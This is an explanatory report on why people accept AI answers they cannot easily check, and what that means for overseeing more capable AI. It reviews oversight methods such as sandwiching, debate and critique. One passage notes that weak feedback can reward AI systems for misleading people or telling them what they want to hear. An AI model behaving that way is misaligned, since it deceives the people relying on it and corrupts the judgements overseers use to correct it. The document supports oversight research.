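# Deference to AI answers that people cannot check, and what it means for overseeing superhuman AI

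## Checking an AI's answer and relying on it

People can check some of the answers they get from AI systems but have to take others on trust. Someone who asks a chatbot to total a dozen receipts can add them up again in a minute or two. A biologist who asks it which of three proteins to study in the laboratory for the next two years may get reasons and references with the answer, but might need most of those two years to find out whether it was right.

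*Deference* is accepting an AI's answer without independently judging whether it is right. Both of these people can defer, but the one with the receipts could easily check the answer instead. Asking the chatbot whether it is sure is not an independent judgement, and neither is asking a second chatbot. *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026), a paper on scientific judgement in AI-assisted research, says that agreement among AI models does not amount to independent verification.

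*Overreliance* is accepting an AI's answer when it is wrong. Deferring to a right answer is therefore not overreliance. A person can also overrely without deferring, by checking a wrong answer carefully but missing the mistake and accepting it. *Verifiability* is how easily and accurately a given person, with given tools, can tell whether an answer is right. It can change while the answer stays the same. For example, a calculator makes the total of the receipts easier to check.

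### Hard to do, hard to check

Researchers who study reliance on AI often don't distinguish between how hard a task is to do, how hard its answer is to check, how expert the checker is, and how reliable the AI is. An experiment on "difficult" questions may vary any one of these or several at once.

Puzzles show most plainly that checking an answer can take much less work than finding it. A sudoku can take an hour to solve and a minute to check. Adding a column of a thousand figures is easy, but checking the total by hand means adding the column again, which takes as much work as the first time. Scientific results also vary in how hard they are to check. Hall (2026), in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, contrasts a mathematical proof, which a reader can test against formal rules, with a prediction of what a protein does, which somebody has to test in a laboratory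 and in a living system.

How hard an answer is to check also depends on the checker's expertise. A bilingual reader can check a French translation of an English letter in a few minutes, but a reader without French has to ask someone else. Checkers may also lack time or attention. *The Socratic PAUSE* uses the term "cognitive gap" for the difference between the effort a check demands and the expertise, attention and capacity the researcher has to spare. An expert who has to check forty results in a morning may have as wide a gap as a novice who has to check one.

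An AI does not necessarily become less reliable on the same questions that people find hard. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) trained an AI model to search the web and judge whether sentences were factually accurate. They compared it with 475 people from an online research platform, screened for general competence but not for skill at fact-checking. The test set contained 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's AI model. The AI rater judged 87.7% of them correctly, compared with 75.1% for the average person and 80.6% for the majority vote of several people per sentence. On the 280 sentences where the AI rater was least confident, its accuracy dropped to 60.5%, while the human majority's dropped only to 71.3%.

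If people in an experiment accept more of an AI's answers on hard exam questions than on easy ones, the reason may be that they cannot check the hard answers, that they know less about the subject, or that they believe, perhaps correctly, that the AI outperforms them by a wider margin on hard questions. In the last case, deferring is a sensible way to get more answers right. To isolate the effect of verifiability, an experimenter has to hold the questions, the people and the AI's accuracy fixed and change only how hard the answers are to check, for instance by giving half the participants the passage each answer comes from.

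### Where human judgement enters AI development

When ordinary users mistakenly trust an AI's answer, they bear the consequences themselves. The stakes are different for an *overseer*, the person (or weaker, trusted model) who judges an AI's output for training, evaluation or use.

Training is the first of these. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers first train a model on an immense number of examples and then refine it in a second stage, post-training. One of the main post-training methods is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's outputs and the training process rewards the kinds they prefer and penalises the kinds they do not. For tasks such as mathematics and programming, developers also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check, such as running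 the code against a set of tests, can replace human judgement. As a result, the judgements that still need a person tend to be those for which nobody has an easy and accurate check, such as whether a piece of advice is sound or a research plan is any good.

A mistaken judgement in training also affects more than the answer being judged. Jain and colleagues warn that when an AI's abilities exceed people's ability to evaluate it, unreliable feedback can reward behaviour that only looks good, such as giving misleading information or telling people what they want to hear (sycophancy).

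Developers rely on human judgement again when they evaluate a model. They alternate between post-training and testing until the model meets their specifications. Many of the tests need a person to decide which answers were right, or to write reference answers that a program uses to mark the model's. In the Google DeepMind study, for example, a separate group of high-quality human raters supplied the "correct" verdict on each of the 1,918 sentences. After release, developers keep collecting users' feedback and use it to correct the system.

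People also review the work that AI does in ordinary use, and computer code is now the largest example inside AI companies. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026) describes the practice of the group at Anthropic that builds the company's programming agent. Once automated reviews were covering most changes in depth, the team began to look for the smallest amount of human review time that does not raise the number of reverts (changes that engineers later undo) or incidents. This is a reasonable target for a software team, but it depends on people noticing mistakes, because an unnoticed flaw adds to neither count.

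### Scalable oversight

All of these uses assume that the overseer can tell good output from bad. *Scalable oversight* refers to methods meant to let an overseer reliably judge the work of a more capable AI. The term's meaning has shifted slightly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) traces it to a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, who used it for the problem of making good use of limited human supervision in training. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) instead emphasizes capability, and discusses supervising systems that may outperform people "on most skills relevant to the task at hand".

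The two definitions describe different problems. A company may have more AI output than its staff can read, even if they could understand every page, or it may have a single page that none of them can judge. Jain and colleagues prefer the term "amplified oversight" for the second problem because "scalable" also suggests covering a large number of items. Bodkin and colleagues think that the volume of output could overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces work that experts cannot understand. In both cases the overseer ends up accepting output without judging it, and the two can look the same from the outside.

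Most proposals for scalable oversight use AI to help the overseer. One model criticises another's work, two models argue opposite sides in front of a human judge, or people and models break a large question into small ones. Researchers have tested several of these protocols in experiments, but Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a leading AI company using one in production.

### Sandwiching

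These methods are hard to test because if an overseer cannot tell whether an AI's answer is right, an experimenter with the same abilities cannot tell whether the overseer judged it correctly. *Sandwiching* is a way around this. The experimenter picks a task at which an AI is more capable than typical people but less capable than experts. Non-experts then try to get reliable work out of the AI using the oversight method under test, without any help from experts, including anything experts have written. When the non-experts are satisfied, the experts mark the result.

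Bowman and colleagues, who developed the design from an untested 2021 proposal, illustrate it with medical advice. A language model has absorbed a great deal of medical research and a great deal of nonsense. The test is whether people with no medical training can get it to give only sound advice without consulting a clinician or a textbook. Experts have to stay out because, with an AI that surpasses every expert, nobody will be able to check the result and the method will have to work the first time.

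The same researchers ran a simplified version, in which they gave people two sets of multiple-choice questions and an AI chat assistant that often made mistakes. One set came from MMLU, a collection of school, university and professional exam questions, many of which require specialised knowledge that the participants lacked. The other came from QuALITY, a reading test on stories of about 5,000 words. On this set participants lacked only time, because a five-minute limit prevented them from reading the whole story.

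| Who answered | MMLU, % correct | QuALITY (five minutes), % correct |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| AI alone, asked directly | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| AI alone, best prompting method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People with the AI | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People working with the AI did better than either did alone, beating the AI's best result on its own by about ten percentage points. This is encouraging for a method as simple as conversation, but it rests on four people per task answering 100 questions in each condition. The researchers had hired five per task and excluded one from each group who did better unaided than the AI. Participants also saw the correct answer after every question, so they could learn which ways of questioning the AI worked, feedback that an overseer of a superhuman system would not get.

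Access to the AI also raised participants' average confidence from 54% to 80% on MMLU and from 38% to 75% on QuALITY. Some of that increase was justified, but on the 84 MMLU questions where participants' pooled answer had the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time. Bowman and colleagues saw participants accept plausible but false claims because they knew too little about the subject and had few ways to check.

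Researchers have since extended the design beyond multiple-choice questions. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), the non-expert is a user who wants a piece of software but cannot fully specify it or reliably judge the result. The AI drafts a requirements document, and an expert who took no part in writing it evaluates the draft. Success is judged by how close the non-expert's supervision comes to achieving what an expert's would have. All such experiments need somebody who knows the answer, so they can only approximate the situation scalable oversight is meant to handle, in which nobody does.

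### Checking as the bottleneck

For most of AI's history good answers were scarce, but in several kinds of work the main shortage is now the time of people able to judge them. The broadest evidence comes from *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech that included a survey of 637 working scientists in the United States and the United Kingdom. Nearly half used AI every day. Those who reported a net time saving estimated it at just under seven hours a week on average, according to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026).

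Codreanu told Hall that, of the scientists who save time by using AI, 89% spend more than a tenth of that time checking its outputs, and 46% spend more than a quarter. For someone with the average saving, a quarter is about an hour and three-quarters a week. About 44% of the scientists said that their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research over the past two years, and 41% said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. These changes are not all about checking AI answers, since the later stages include physical experiments and data collection, which were slow before AI. The researchers recruited the scientists through online panels, so heavy users of AI may be over-represented. The figures also don't show what scientists check and what they accept without checking.

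The imbalance is sharper inside the AI companies. Bodkin and colleagues note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report using AI to write 75% or more of their new code. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Anthropic has predicted that if reviewers cannot keep pace with its AI, Claude, "human review will become the bottleneck to AI development". Some people at these companies have stopped trying to keep pace. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They also note that Anthropic classes 26% of its research and development work as led by Claude, meaning that a human supervises and approves the output but need not understand it.

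An overseer who skips some checks is not necessarily doing a bad job, but it matters which answers go unchecked. If people mostly accept answers they could easily have tested, later tests have a fair chance of exposing the mistakes. When answers are hard to test, later tests are unlikely to expose the mistakes, which may stand for years or be used to train the next model. It therefore matters for oversight whether people rely on AI more when its answers are harder to check.

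## How a person decides whether to check

Checking an answer takes time and effort, and if an AI is usually right, most checks find no errors. A person who wants to use their effort well should therefore check some answers and accept the rest. A simple rule is to check an answer when the expected benefit of checking outweighs the time and effort it takes.

A check pays off only if the answer is wrong and the check exposes the mistake. Let *r* be the AI's believed reliability, meaning how likely the person thinks the answer is to be right. Let *s* be the *catch rate*, the chance that a check exposes a wrong answer, *L* the loss from accepting a wrong answer, and *c* the cost of checking. The person gains by checking when

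(1 − *r*) × *s* × *L* > *c*

Suppose an office worker asks an AI for a spreadsheet formula and believes that it gets such things right nine times in ten (*r* = 0.9). A wrong formula would take 100 minutes to fix later, and a check takes 5 minutes. If the worker's checks catch 80% of mistakes, a check saves 0.1 × 0.8 × 100 = 8 minutes on average, so it is worth making. If they catch only 30%, a check saves 3 minutes on average but takes 5, so the worker does better to defer, even though the AI is wrong just as often.

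This version of the rule leaves out the work of correcting a mistake after finding it, and the chance that a check rejects a right answer. Both make checking less worthwhile.

A more capable AI makes fewer mistakes on the tasks people already give it, which raises *r*. People then give it harder tasks, on which they are worse at spotting mistakes (lower *s*) and take longer to look for them (higher *c*). All three changes favour deference, so a person can stop checking hard answers without being lazy or gullible. With *r* = 0.98, *s* = 0.3 and *c* = 20 minutes, a 20-minute check saves about half a minute on average. A mistake would have to lose the person more than 55 hours before checking saved more time than it took, compared with about an hour in the first example. The AI may also make more mistakes on the harder tasks, but even if *r* falls back to 0.9, the check saves only 3 minutes.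 Higher stakes are the main thing that could make checking worthwhile again.

### The maze experiments

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues tested whether people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit. Earlier experiments had mostly found that people accepted just as many wrong answers when the AI explained its answers, and some researchers blamed built-in biases in human thinking. Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected the reason was that the explanations had not made checking any easier. In one of those experiments, people estimated the calories in a photographed meal, and the AI explained its total by giving a figure for each ingredient. Judging those figures takes about as much effort as estimating the calories unaided.

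Their five studies had 731 online participants. Each participant saw mazes with four possible exits and had to find the one that could be reached from the start. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot tests. Some participants saw only the suggested exit, so they had to solve the maze to check it. Others also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, this path went through a wall, so they could check the answer by following the path.

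The table compares pairs of conditions by how often people accepted the AI's wrong suggestions. The differences are on the statistical model's scale, not in percentage points. Where the 95% credible interval includes zero, there was no clear difference.

| Study | First condition | Second condition | Extra overreliance in the first (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Medium maze, exit only | Easy maze, exit only | 3.97 (2.53 to 5.48) |
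| 1 | Easy maze, exit only | Easy maze, highlighted path | 0.16 (−1.68 to 2.17) |
| 1 | Medium maze, exit only | Medium maze, highlighted path | 0.92 (−0.31 to 2.08) |
| 1 | Hard maze, exit only | Hard maze, highlighted path | 1.74 (0.89 to 2.76) |
| 2 | Medium maze, written path | Medium maze, highlighted path | 1.63 (0.56 to 2.78) |
| 2 | Hard maze, written path | Hard maze, highlighted path | 1.63 (0.69 to 2.57) |
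| 4 | Hard maze, 1-cent bonus | Hard maze, 50-cent bonus | 0.93 (0.41 to 1.46) |

In the first study, people who saw only the exit accepted more wrong answers on medium mazes (25 × 25 squares) than on easy ones (10 × 10). Highlighting the path reduced overreliance on hard mazes (50 × 50) but made no clear difference on easy or medium ones. This fits the rule, because the path saves people little effort on a maze they can solve at a glance but a lot on one that would take them minutes.

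The second study comes closest to isolating verifiability. The mazes, the AI's accuracy and the content of the explanation stayed the same, but participants read the path as a list of words ("left, up, right") and had to trace it themselves. They accepted more wrong answers than people who saw the highlighted path. In an exploratory analysis, they did no better than people who had no explanation. The comparison between the written and highlighted paths is weaker because the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two groups. They recruited the written-path group separately and used the highlighted-path group from the first study.

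To make the AI's mistakes on the hard mazes as obvious as possible, the researchers in the third study turned the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. The group is tiny, but the result suggests that people do not go along with an AI when they can see it is wrong.

The fourth study varied the bonus for each correct maze. If following the highlighted path exposes every mistake, and one suggestion in five is wrong, checking a suggestion earns an average of 0.2 cents with the 1-cent bonus and 10 cents with the 50-cent bonus. The larger bonus reduced overreliance, but by less than showing the path did in the same study (0.93 against 2.47). One possible reason is that people already wanted to get the mazes right, so a bonus fifty times larger increased their overall incentive by much less than fifty times.

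In the last study, 76 people chose between earning 100 credits for doing a maze without the path and earning fewer credits for doing it with the path. The researchers adjusted the lower offer after each choice to find out how much pay people would give up for the path. People gave up about 17 credits more on medium mazes than on easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for a written one.

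These results support the cost-benefit account, but a maze is an unusually favourable case. Anyone could see that a wrong path broke a rule, whereas an AI's explanation of a wrong medical or legal answer may contain no visible flaw. An easy and decisive check reduced overreliance in the maze task, but many explanations do not offer one. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that they used perfect explanations, which real systems do not provide.

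### Checking on someone else's behalf

The maze participants kept whatever bonus they earned, but employees and paid raters often check answers for somebody else and bear only part of the loss if they miss a mistake. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) analyses this situation mathematically. In its model, a worker can do a task by hand, give it to an AI and check the result, or give it to an AI without checking. A worker who finds a mistake redoes the task by hand, and may get it wrong.

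As in the rule above, the gain from checking is the chance that the AI is wrong, times the chance that the check exposes the mistake, times the value of redoing the task, minus the time and effort of checking. Workers choose what is best for themselves, but their employer usually has more at stake.

In the paper's illustrative example, handing a task to the AI unchecked can benefit the worker but hurt the employer. The worker gets 75% of tasks right and the AI 65%. The difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the employer. Handing over a task lowers the chance of success by ten percentage points, so the worker loses 1.4 units on average. If doing the task by hand takes 2 units of effort, the worker still gains 0.6 overall. The employer loses 2.6 units on average and gets back only 0.6, because it bears just 30% of the burden of the worker's effort.

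Under the same assumptions, a better AI can make the results worse. Suppose a faster worker can do the task with only 1 unit of effort. With the AI at 65%, the expected loss from handing the task over unchecked is greater than the effort saved, so the worker does it by hand. If the AI improves to 70%, the expected loss falls to 0.7 units, which is less than the effort saved, and a worker who is bad at checking starts to hand tasks over unchecked. The success rate then drops from 75% to 70%, although the worker has made no error of reasoning. A worker who is good at checking can use the AI and still catch many of its mistakes, so the employer may gain. In the model, workers switch abruptly between ways of working, so two workers with almost the same checking skill can behave quite differently.

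Huang and colleagues also show how to fit the model to real data, using a clinician who read chest X-rays with and without an AI's help. Over 38 cases, the clinician matched the experts on all 14 conditions in 17 cases (44.7%) alone and 15 (39.5%) with the AI, a difference of only two cases. The AI by itself matched them in 14 (36.8%). With the AI, the clinician took about a third less time per case. The fitted model assumes that the clinician handed every case to the AI and then checked its answer. If so, those checks caught only about 9% of the AI's mistakes. The researchers present the exercise as an illustration, not as a test of the model.

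The same conflict of interest can arise in AI training. A rater who earns a fixed sum per answer loses little by approving a bad one, but the developer may then train an AI on the mistake. In the model of employers and workers, more workers check if the employer can observe checking and pays for it. The maze study instead paid a bonus for correct answers, which is harder to do when nobody knows the correct answer.

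### Felt confidence

People deciding whether to check rarely know how reliable the AI is or how many of its mistakes they would catch. They go by how sure they feel, and small misjudgments can change the decision. If the office worker in the first example thinks the AI is right 97% of the time when the true figure is 90%, a check seems to save 2.4 minutes instead of 8, and the worker skips it. People can also underestimate an AI and waste effort on work it would have done well.

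*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025) measured people's confidence in themselves and in the AI separately. In the first experiment, 200 American adults planned four events, such as a camping trip and a staff retreat. Before planning each event, they rated both kinds of confidence from 1 to 7. They could then ask for advice that the researchers had generated in advance with GPT-4, and they did so for 81% of the events.

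People asked for advice more often when they felt less sure of their own planning and more sure of the AI. Those who asked also followed the advice more closely when they felt this way. More than half of the plans that people wrote with advice scored above 80% on a measure of similarity to the AI's text. The researchers did not manipulate confidence, so these links do not prove that it causes reliance. They also asked how confident people were in planning an event, not in spotting flaws in a plan.

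The researchers had also removed one important step from each piece of advice. The missing step appeared in 15% of the plans by people who had seen the advice, compared with 30% of the plans by people who had declined it. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so in a second experiment the researchers randomly assigned 300 people to receive advice or not, and removed three steps from each piece. People with advice included 18% of the missing steps, compared with 25% for people without it. The plans made with advice were still fuller overall, with 55.5% of the steps in a model answer compared with 43.5%. Using the advice was therefore sensible, even though it made people more likely to leave out the steps it lacked.

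Receiving advice also raised people's confidence in the AI, although nobody had yet marked their plans. The increase did not last until the next event, which they planned without help. But if smooth experience with an AI raises trust over longer periods, people could overestimate its reliability without ever seeing evidence about its accuracy.

### How deference can build on itself

Someone who accepts an AI's answers unchecked seldom finds out which were wrong. A person who overestimates the AI may therefore stop making the checks that would have corrected that belief. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) simulates this process in a group of 400 people over 100 rounds. In each round, every simulated person does a task alone, accepts the AI's answer, or checks it. Those who check learn how good the answer was, while those who accept it unchecked get a weaker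 and overly favourable impression.

The simulated people also see whether their neighbours accepted answers without checking, and are more inclined to do the same if their neighbours did. A programmer who hears respected colleagues say they barely read their code any more might feel a similar pull. Biswas varied the strength of this peer influence in simulations with a poor AI and hard tasks. The checking rate was 29% with no peer influence and 0.2% at the strongest setting, while a measure of overreliance that gives more weight to worse mistakes rose from 0.30 to 0.52. Checking declined smoothly as peer influence increased, without the sudden tipping point that simplified equations predict under some conditions.

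Biswas then tried three remedies, starting from a moderate level of peer influence at which the checking rate was 4%. Cutting the effort of checking by three-quarters helped least, raising the rate to 12%. Weakening the peer influence by 40% raised it to 17%, and letting people see and copy their neighbours' checking raised it to 100%.

There are good reasons to doubt that ranking. Biswas made the pull of seeing others check more than three times as strong as the pull of seeing them not check, so the comparison was uneven. A separate analysis in the paper found that, when the AI was poor and the tasks were hard, the effort of checking affected overreliance more than any other setting did. Biswas also did not fit the simulation to data on real people. Still, the simulation identifies a possible influence that the maze studies could not have detected, because each of their participants worked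 alone.

People's ability to check AI answers may also change as they use AI. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) tested 67 people at the start, middle and end of a four-week period. In each session, participants judged whether four news items, each a headline with an image, were real or fake. They then discussed the items with a chatbot, judged them again, and finally judged new items without help. The chatbot argued for the correct answer, and the researchers had already removed items it misclassified, so participants had good reason to trust it.

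People were about 21 percentage points more accurate with the chatbot than before the discussion. When they judged new items alone immediately afterwards, they were 15.3 points less accurate in week 4 than in week 0. Almost all of the decline came from people mistaking fake items for real ones.

This drop is between items that people judged just after using the chatbot in the first session and in the last, though MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes it as a decline from before the study started. Accuracy at the start of each session, before people used the chatbot, is a better measure of lasting skill. It fell by 6.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 15.3 to a rise of 1.7, so the decline may be due to chance. Rani and colleagues suggest that short-term dependence or tiredness explains at least part of the larger drop. They had no comparison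 group that did the task without a chatbot, so people may have just grown bored with judging news items.

How the chatbot talked to people may also matter. In an exploratory analysis, participants tended to be better at detecting fakes on their own afterwards if the chatbot had asked them guiding questions (a correlation of 0.29). The researchers tested many conversational strategies, so some correlations of this size could arise by chance.

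The study does not establish whether relying on AI makes people worse at spotting its mistakes. If it does, they catch a smaller share of them and take longer over each check, so even someone who correctly weighs the effort of checking against the benefit has less reason to check again.

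## Whether people defer more when answers are harder to check

People who weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit should accept more answers unchecked as checking gets harder. Whether they do is a separate question from how much they defer overall. The *level* of deference is the share of an AI's answers that people accept without judging them, and the *slope* is how much that share changes as the answers get harder to check.

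Someone who accepts 80% of answers unchecked, whether checking would take a minute or a day, defers often but no more when answers are harder to check. Someone who accepts 20% of the answers that take a minute to check and 60% of those that take a day defers much more as checking gets harder. Tests of oversight that use questions with known answers, which somebody can usually check, would give a fair idea of how much the first person defers on answers that are harder to check, but would underestimate it for the second.

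### Accepting wrong answers

The clearest evidence that people defer heavily comes from questions the AI almost always gets wrong. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Each person was asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. Some could also get an answer from an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions, so the model tended to give made-up answers.

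People chose whether to ask the AI in the first four experiments (1a to 3), but its answer appeared automatically in the last. Where the table says "paid", people earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost by declining.

| Experiment | Declined to answer, without AI | Declined to answer, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
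| 1a, unpaid | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b, unpaid | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2, unpaid | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, paid | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3, unpaid | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, paid | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4, unpaid | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4, paid | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

With the AI, people almost stopped saying they did not know. They also got fewer answers right, so some people must have answered wrongly where they would otherwise have been right. In the one experiment that measured confidence, unpaid participants rated theirs at 29.6 out of 100 without the AI and 75.9 with it.

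Payment slightly reduced how often people used the AI. In experiment 3, which reminded people of the payment before every question, paid participants consulted the AI on 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 for unpaid ones. Under the payment rules, answering made financial sense only for someone more than 50% likely to be right. Paid participants without the AI roughly broke even, while those with it lost about 6 cents a question on average. The sums were small, and nobody could win or lose more than 60 cents.

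Marcoccia and colleagues argue that their participants were not sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the tool was unreliable. But the participants did not know that, and someone who has found chatbots right about most things could reasonably expect one to know the colour of a football shirt. Some newer models did answer most of the six questions correctly when the researchers tried them. The experiments therefore show how people treat an AI's answer when they have little else to go on, but not whether they would be as quick to answer with an AI that is usually right.

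These results also provide little evidence about whether people defer more as answers get harder to check. Marcoccia and colleagues report that the effect held for both well-known and obscure films, but people can't necessarily check the details of a well-known film from memory. Also, only 1% to 8% of answers were "I don't know", so that share could hardly fall further on harder questions.

### Wrong answers that people could have checked

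People also follow wrong answers they could check with a little arithmetic. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) used seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which an answer comes to mind quickly but is wrong. In the test's best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents.

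In the first of three experiments, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a short explanation. Those with access consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

Reports of this research give two figures for how often people followed wrong AI answers, about 80% and about 73%. The higher figure comes from the first experiment alone. Ars Technica's *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds* gives the lower figure, 73.2%, which pools all three experiments and a small extra online sample. The pool includes people who worked under a time limit and people who were paid for right answers.

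Both figures count only the cases in which a person consulted the chatbot and it was wrong. In the first experiment, people did not consult the chatbot on 47% of the puzzles it would have got wrong, so they consulted it and followed its wrong answer on about 42% of those puzzles. Even the 42% figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answer was the tempting one, which some people would have given anyway.

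The chatbot's effect on accuracy is a better guide to deference. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with access to the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong, which is about 14 percentage points lower than people working alone. Assuming the wrong chatbot didn't lower accuracy among people who never opened it, the drop among those who did was about 27 points.

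In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had got it right. They still followed more than half of the chatbot's wrong answers, but they rejected 42.3% of them, compared with 20.0% in the group without payment or feedback. Many people could therefore catch the mistakes when they had a reason to look and could see that the chatbot was unreliable.

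The puzzle and film studies show that people can defer heavily to AI whether or not they can check its answers. Neither study shows how much the difficulty of checking adds to deference. Comparing the puzzles, which people could check, with the film questions, which they mostly could not, doesn't show this either, because the studies measured different things. One mainly counted how often people declined to answer, and the other how often they followed the chatbot. The participants, the payments and the AI's error rates differed too.

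People who can check an answer do not always do so. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) studied people searching for information with a chatbot. Some participants accepted answers unchecked although they had fact-checking tools, and others "checked" an answer by asking the same chatbot. Participants also agreed more often with a chatbot with a warm manner, specifically when it was wrong. A warm manner does not make an answer harder to check, so how often people accept answers can depend on more than how hard the answers are to check.

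### Automation bias

Long before chatbots, psychologists studied a similar behaviour called *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated aid. It can lead people to follow wrong advice despite evidence against it (an error of commission) or to miss a problem because the aid raised no alarm (an error of omission). Marcoccia and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made fewer errors of commission when they were accountable for their accuracy.

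*Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017) reviewed the evidence with health care in mind and found that people showed automation bias even when they had only one task, if checking the aid's advice was complicated. Some researchers had thought the bias arose mainly when people had several things to do at once, as pilots do. A clinician who wants to check a suggested diagnosis, for example, may have to weigh the symptoms, test results and patient's history again. The review provides some of the most direct evidence that people defer more as checking gets harder, but it compared studies that differed in many other ways. Varying the difficulty of checking within one experiment would be a firmer test.

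### Harder tasks

In such experiments, people can accept more wrong answers without checking any less. Suppose people check 70% of answers however hard they are, and their checks expose 90% of the mistakes in easy answers but only 30% of those in hard ones. They will accept 37% of the wrong easy answers and 79% of the wrong hard ones. Overreliance more than doubles, even though people defer no more often. Researchers can separate overreliance from deference only if they record whether people checked, and many studies lack that record. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) sorts earlier experiments by whether they measured scepticism, verification or reliance. Experiments on law-school admission questions and on a difficult quiz are among those it lists as measuring only reliance.

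In the largest set of experiments on difficulty, *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, Bogert and colleagues (2021) asked roughly 1,500 people to estimate the number of people in photographs of crowds. After a first guess, participants saw advice labelled either as an algorithm's or as the average guess of 5,000 other people, and could then change their answer. The easy pictures were enlarged corners of the hard ones, and the crowds ranged from 15 people in the easiest picture to 5,000 in the hardest.

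The researchers measured reliance as "weight on advice", the distance people moved from their first guess divided by the distance between that guess and the advice. Someone who guesses 200, sees advice of 300 and changes their answer to 250 has a weight of 0.5. In the first experiment, the weight was 0.15 higher on hard pictures than on easy ones.

People also relied more on the crowd's advice when the pictures were hard, so most of this rise was not specific to algorithms. The label "algorithm" added 0.036 to 0.038 to the rise in each of the three experiments, a small but consistent effect. In the first two experiments the advice was exactly right, whatever its label, so people were right to rely on it more when their own guesses were poor.

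In the third experiment, half of the advice was bad, giving double the true number. People gave good advice about 0.11 more weight than bad advice overall, but the researchers' coding of the data implies that this gap was 0.146 smaller on hard pictures than on easy ones. People therefore seem to have been worse at telling good advice from bad on hard pictures. That makes sense, since a doubled count is easier to notice for a picture of 15 people than for one of 5,000. But the large crowds were harder both to count and to check, so the experiments cannot separate the two effects.

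Participants in *Guided By AI* (Ha, Monadjemi and Ottley, 2024) had up to ten minutes to search a map of 2,000 social media posts for signs of an epidemic, and most had an AI that suggested posts to look at. The study varied difficulty by changing the share of posts that concerned illness, which was about 36% in the easy version and about 9% in the hard one. The AI had suggested 50% of the posts that people acted on in the easy version and 57% in the hard one. The share of accepted suggestions that were irrelevant also rose, from 1.45% to 2.97%.

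Ha and colleagues conclude that people overrelied more on the AI when the task was harder. But the hard version made relevant posts harder to find, not harder to check, since people could read any post in either version by moving the cursor over it. The AI's suggestions were also less accurate in the hard version, so people who checked just as carefully would still have let more mistakes through. The error rates are much lower than in the film and puzzle experiments, which suggests that people catch most of an AI's mistakes when reading a post takes a few seconds and shows them whether the AI is right.

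Unfamiliar cases, meaning those unlike a machine-learning model's training data, are another source of difficulty. In *You'd Better Stop!*, Chiang and Yin (2021) found that participants relied on a model more for unfamiliar cases than for familiar ones. This is worrying because models often do worse on unfamiliar cases, which gives people reason to be more careful. But a case can be unfamiliar without being hard to check, and people who know little about a case may be right to think they would do badly on their own.

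### Harder checks on the same task

Comparing written and highlighted paths in the maze experiments comes closer to isolating verifiability, because it changes the effort of checking while keeping the task the same. Few other experiments do this.

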